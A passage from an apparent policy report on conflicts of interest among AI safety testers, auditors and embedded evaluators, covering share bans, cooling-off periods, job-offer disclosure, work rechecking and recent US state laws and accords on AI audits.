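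| Disclosure of job talks | Senior US officials must report negotiations | Cover every tester, including guest researchers |
| Two-person sign-off | US patent supervisors approve examiners' decisions | Have the second person rerun part of the test |
| Published meeting logs | Chile and the European Commission publish meetings; a British review proposed recording lobbyists' contacts with more officials | Publish managers' meetings and keep a confidential log for testers |
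| Paid, role-based cooling-off | Germany pays ministers whom it bars from a job; British departments can extend the period for particular posts | Set the limit by what the tester saw, whatever her rank |

Under 5 CFR 5501.104, US Food and Drug Administration staff who file financial disclosures, along with their spouses and minor children, generally may not own shares in a company that makes at least a tenth of its sales from products the agency regulates. A percentage threshold would work badly for AI, because Google and Microsoft earn so much from other products that their sales from frontier models might fall below it. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI institute could name them in its rule instead, along with any company that owns a large stake in one. It would have to exempt diversified funds, or staff would struggle to save for retirement.

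Unlisted shares make the ban expensive. If each of the 21 recruits owned $2 million of them, buying them out would cost $42 million, over four times CAISSI's annual budget. The government would also end up owning shares in the companies it tests. Ian Hogarth accepted a better arrangement in Britain, under which he received what his shares were worth on the day he took the post. Taking away only later gains would not be enough, because the tester would still lose money if the developer did badly. The most likely way around the ban is to pass shares to an adult relative or to a friend who quietly agrees to sell them back. Requiring a signed declaration every year would at least mean that anyone who did this had to lie in writing.

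If a tester had to leave a developer's tests whenever it approached her about a job, the developer could remove its strictest tester by making her an offer. The code should require that an approach she refuses be logged, but that she be moved only if she shows interest. She should report approaches to an ethics officer instead of her manager, because she may stay quiet if she fears her manager will think she is leaving. These rules do not cover a tester who hopes for an offer but has not had one, like the patent examiners who favoured firms that never hired them.

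The patent office is also a warning about sign-off, because supervisors' approval there was mostly a formality and did not stop the favours. A second signature on a test report would probably do no better unless the second person repeated some of the work. In the earlier invented example, the tester had a 2% chance of exposure, and raising it to 7% was enough to make her report a weakness in full. A colleague could achieve that by rerunning a random tenth of the attacks, if she spotted a softened result half the time:

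**0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07**

Checking each tester's work would add about a tenth to the time the institute spends on a test, which matters when the developer allows only a few days. In biology, the only specialist without ties to a developer would have to check everyone's work. The British and American institutes could lend each other specialists for models that both test. Two colleagues who hope to work for the same company might still go easy on each other's reports, so the institute should choose the checker by lot. The checker also needs a log of every attack the tester tried, or she won't notice if the tester stopped early.

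Keeping meeting logs takes less time than officials tend to fear. If 30 testers each had five contacts a week with developers and spent three minutes recording each one, logging would take the institute seven and a half hours a week, about a fifth of one person's time. It could take even less if all technical questions went through one shared message channel that keeps its own record. The institute could publish records of managers' meetings online once the model concerned is on sale, so that the log would not reveal an unreleased product. Conversations at conferences and between old friends would mostly go unrecorded, unless one person reported the other.

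Cooling-off periods are the hardest of the five rules on the people they bind, so they should vary with what a tester knows. One possible version follows.

| What she did in her last year | Limit for the next year | Does the government pay her? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the hiring company's models | She may join, but may not prepare its models for government tests or coach colleagues who deal with the institute | No, because she can work |
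| Saw a rival's unreleased model | She may join, but may not work on competing features until the rival releases it | Only if the company has no other work for her |
| Led a testing team or drafted standards | She may not join any frontier developer | Yes, her full salary |
| Handled payroll or office computers | None | No |

If ten people left the institute each year, two of them team leaders, paying those two $170,000 each would cost $340,000, about 3% of CAISSI's budget. Paying all ten under a full ban on employment would cost $1.7 million, or 17%. Developers could fund these allowances through a levy, without paying anyone directly. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its new AI safety law, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

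The limits in the table cover a company's models in general, because a ban tied to one named model would soon be obsolete. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already change their models almost every week, and concludes that rules should apply to the company instead of the model. The argument applies equally to former testers. A developer could still get round the limits by placing a tester with one of its investors or a consultancy for a year, so the code would have to cover paid advice as well as employment.

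### What developers would have to do

A developer can see some conflicts more easily than an AI institute can, because its recruitment staff know whom they have approached and its finance staff know who still owns its shares. A duty to report offers would require the company to tell the institute's ethics officer before it discussed a job with anyone who had tested its models in the past year. The officer could compare these notices with the testers' own reports, so an offer would stay hidden only if both the company and the tester failed to report it.

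A company that hires a former tester would have to keep her off related work. It could send the institute an annual list of the former officials it employs and their duties, signed by a named executive. Outsiders can't check what she tells her new colleagues privately, but those colleagues might know, and a signed list would give them a specific statement to contradict.

Developers could also make it easier for their staff to leave for government. A one-off purchase of a recruit's shares could trigger the two-year American recusal for unusual payments. A standing promise to buy back the shares of anyone who leaves for a public testing job should avoid this, because the payment would be part of the company's normal practice. The company should also stop holding jobs open for people on leave, since a promised job would still tie them to the company after they sold their shares.

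Exit contracts can also tie a tester to her former employer. A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise the company, sometimes in return for money or shares. A tester bound by one might hesitate to write that her old company's safeguards are poor, even if a court would never enforce the promise against an official report. The Illinois law bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees telling the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but mediocre safeguards may fall well short of that. A release letter could go further and free her to criticise the company in her official work and to tell the institute about safety problems she saw in her old job.

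### Whether testing agreements could carry these duties

Testing agreements look like a convenient place for such duties, because each developer already signs one and the government would need no new law. The agreements could cover reports of job offers, lists of former officials, share buy-backs and release letters. These duties would put little burden on a developer and wouldn't stop anyone from taking a job.

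Developers may even want some limits on hiring. Each shows its unreleased models to testers who could later work for a rival. A clause that kept former testers from competing work for a few months would protect each developer's secrets, so a developer might accept limits on its own hiring if its rivals were bound too.

The institute might give up something more valuable to get these clauses. A developer might accept limits on hiring in exchange for a shorter test or the right to comment on a draft report. An institute could avoid much of this haggling by offering every developer the same published terms. The US government has been moving away from published terms. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models, and objected to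 a confidential process for giving the government early access. If the terms stay secret, outsiders can't tell what either side conceded.

Breaches are also awkward to punish. If the institute stopped testing the company's models, the public would suffer as much as the company. The institute would do better to announce the breach and stop allowing the company to mention the tests publicly, which would remove part of the appeal of outside testing for the company.

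Limits on hiring raise legal problems that the other duties do not. American antitrust law forbids most agreements between employers not to hire certain workers, so developers couldn't safely agree on such limits among themselves. California, where several of them are based, also voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. The March 2026 draft in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* would override that law to impose a 12-month ban on AI auditors joining companies they had audited. The duties to report and release can therefore reasonably be set by agreement, but restrictions on later jobs should be in a statute.

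### Private auditors

Governments are starting to rely on private auditors as well as their own testers. Like an official, a private auditor may hope for a job with the developer she checks, and the developer usually chooses and pays her firm. Legislators in California and Illinois have written some rules for these conflicts. The White House and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on outside checks in a September 2026 accord.

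| | SB 813, California | AB 1405, California | SB 315, Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No, but auditors must register before doing certain audits | Yes, every year | It has promised to, without legal force |
| May pay depend on the result? | No | No specific rule | No | Not mentioned |
| Financial ties | The auditor must manage conflicts under criteria still to come | Banned if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Not mentioned |
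| Auditor worked for the developer in the past year | Left to the criteria | Banned if she had a material role in what she would audit | The report must list any conflict | Not mentioned |
| Job talks during the audit | Left to the criteria | Banned | The report must list any conflict | Not mentioned |
| Job at the developer afterwards | Left to the criteria | Allowed | No limit in the audit rules | Not mentioned |

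SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors. According to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, and must consider whether an auditor is independent of the company it assesses. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. BSA, a trade association for software companies, complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications. The complaint is fair, even though BSA's members have an interest in avoiding audits, because a developer that can choose among designated auditors has a reason to pick a weak one, and vague criteria would allow more weak auditors to be designated.

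AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on staff. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. Earlier versions also barred her from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban, so she can now start job talks as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them, though it probably knows much less about AI models than about accounting.

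The law may also apply to few audits at first. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, and only for audits that check compliance with state law. California does not require developers to commission these audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Illinois law as unique in requiring them. The Illinois audits are annual and begin in 2028 at the earliest, and a developer that fails to commission one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. California's rules on job talks do not seem to cover an auditor who checks compliance only with the Illinois law.

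Illinois bans financial interests between the developer and the firm that audits it. The ban doesn't clearly cover shares in the developer owned by an individual member of the audit team, though the audit report must list the team and its conflicts. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's coin-jar experiments suggest that readers will not discount the findings enough to account for disclosed conflicts. Banning everyone on the team from owning such shares would serve readers better than disclosure.

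The accord leaves far more open. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026) and to have an independent board committee receive the results. The quoted wording does not define independence, so a developer could keep the promise by hiring a firm founded by its own former staff. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

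Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested a firmer version in which auditors might report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials would still need their own testers to judge an audit's quality.

### The one-year rule for accountants

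American law on company accounts contains the limit that California dropped. Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit within the year before the new audit began. The accountant may still take the job, but if the company hires her too soon, it must find another auditor.

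If the rule were applied to AI, a developer that hired its lead auditor as head of safety would have to replace the auditing firm for the next annual audit. That could be a serious inconvenience because there are few qualified firms, and the state would not have to police anyone's career. But the rule covers only the most senior posts, and the people a developer wants to hire from an AI auditor are often engineers, so it would have to be extended to anyone who tested the company's models or wrote the findings.

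A developer with a strict auditor might also welcome the penalty, because hiring one member of the audit team would get rid of the whole firm. A state agency could remove the temptation by choosing the replacement itself.

Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI auditor could depend heavily on the fees from each one, and no rule on jobs can solve that. International ethics standards for accountants require extra safeguards when a listed company supplies more than 15% of its auditor's fees for two years running. An AI auditor whose clients paid equal fees would need at least seven of them to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay it. Auditors could reduce this dependence by also working for banks and hospitals that use AI, or a public body could collect the fees and assign the auditors.

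### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for months, watching how it trains and tests its models. She may notice problems that a tester with a few days' access would miss. But she also eats lunch with the people she assesses, and needs their goodwill to get things like computer access and explanations of test results. She therefore faces stronger pressures than a visiting auditor to be loyal to the developer and share its outlook.

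Bank examiners are the closest precedent for evaluators embedded at AI developers, because some examiners work full-time at one large bank. Federal law generally bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave government, from taking a job at a bank they had continuing responsibility for. Embedded evaluators need at least the same limit. Moving them to a different developer every year or so would also help, because they would have less time to become part of the team. But each company would have to spend time teaching newcomers its systems.

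An evaluator also needs to keep evidence. The Illinois law lets a developer restrict what its auditors copy, retain or take away, and require them to read documents on its premises. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence supporting their results for at least ten years. An evaluator who had to satisfy both could leave a sealed copy with a third party. Without that copy, if she accused the company of hiding a dangerous result, the company might hold all the proof.

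### Whether strict rules would empty the institutes

The most common objection is that few engineers would accept these limits along with a government salary. The research on cooling-off periods partly supports this, since strict limits do appear to discourage some candidates.

But some of the rules burden her much more than others. Rechecking a tenth of her attacks takes up the institute's time but barely affects her. A share ban is bearable if the developer buys back her shares at a fair price, but ruinous if it refuses. The cooling-off rules above would let most testers join a developer but limit what they did there.

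In the invented institute, suppose the whole package deterred a third of the 21 recruits from developers. Twenty-three testers would remain, 14 of them with industry experience. If those 14 no longer owned shares, more people could test each model than when recruits keep their shares and only nine testers are free of a conflict. In biology, though, there might be no gain. If the seven deterred included all four specialists from developers, one specialist would remain, the same number as are free of a conflict when recruits keep their shares. An institute should therefore be able to grant a waiver to someone with a rare skill, provided that it publishes the waiver and has someone else check that person's work.

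An institute can also lose staff for reasons unrelated to ethics rules. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes departures from CAISI while it had little money and no permanent head. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Better funding would probably help recruitment more than relaxing a share ban, although if a developer's lobbying secured that funding, the centre's staff would have a new reason to favour the developer.

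### Whether conflict claims become weapons

Collin Burns was removed from the top job at the American centre, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His case shows how a former employer can become a political liability. A stricter code might give hostile officials more accusations to make. Companies could also use it to file complaints against testers who had embarrassed them.

Clear rules make this harder, because an accuser has to name the rule and the facts. Before an appointment, a career ethics officer could decide in writing what the candidate may work on, using the same test whichever company she came from. Anyone who later wanted her removed for a conflict would have to show what had changed. AB 1405's procedure is worth copying. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, but the state must give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem before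 removing the auditor from the register.

Such a procedure would prevent a president from presenting a director's dismissal as a finding about her ethics, but it wouldn't stop him from replacing a director he can dismiss at will. It also depends on an ethics officer who doesn't answer to the people making the accusation. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to work under two presidential advisers. An ethics officer who also worked under those advisers would find it hard to rule against them.

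### Whether rules on officials miss the real problem

The deepest objection is that an honest tester with no shares and no job offer may still see AI as the developers do, because nearly everything she knows about it comes from them. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, gives an example of other views being left out in a way that no conflict-of-interest code would have prevented. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, Oduro asked that every proposed working group on AI safety consider civil society's concerns. NIST did not do so, and the one group devoted to society and technology became a group on safety and security.

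Some people would take much of the regulatory work away from a single government body. According to NDTV, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an independent, industry-led overseer similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ball would let the government license several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so developers would not depend on one regulator's understanding of the technology.

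Competition works only if it rewards the right behaviour. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which a private regulator chooses whether to invest in good testing, and AI companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be. Suppose good testing costs the regulator an extra $1 million per company and the government will pay up to $3 million. If the government pays only when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour, companies facing good testing behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million per company. It soon stops investing, so the companies stop being careful.

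Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. The careful regulator keeps $2 million, and the careless one risks getting nothing. The scheme's weakness is that the government needs its own expert testers to discover what the regulator missed, and those testers would have all the conflicts of interest that competition was meant to avoid.

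The model also matches each company with a regulator, so it does not show what happens when developers shop around for the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they would face strong pressure, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth much more to a developer than a mild report from an institute that can't stop a release. The developer would therefore have more reason to reward a lenient certifier, and the certifier's staff would have the same few companies as prospective employers. Bova and colleagues ask whether AI companies might buy up the new regulators, which would move their whole staff into the industry at once.

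Private regulators would therefore need limits on share ownership and later jobs that are at least as strict as an institute's. Government testers can depend less on developers by running experiments on their own computers and paying outside critics to challenge a draft standard before the institute adopts it.
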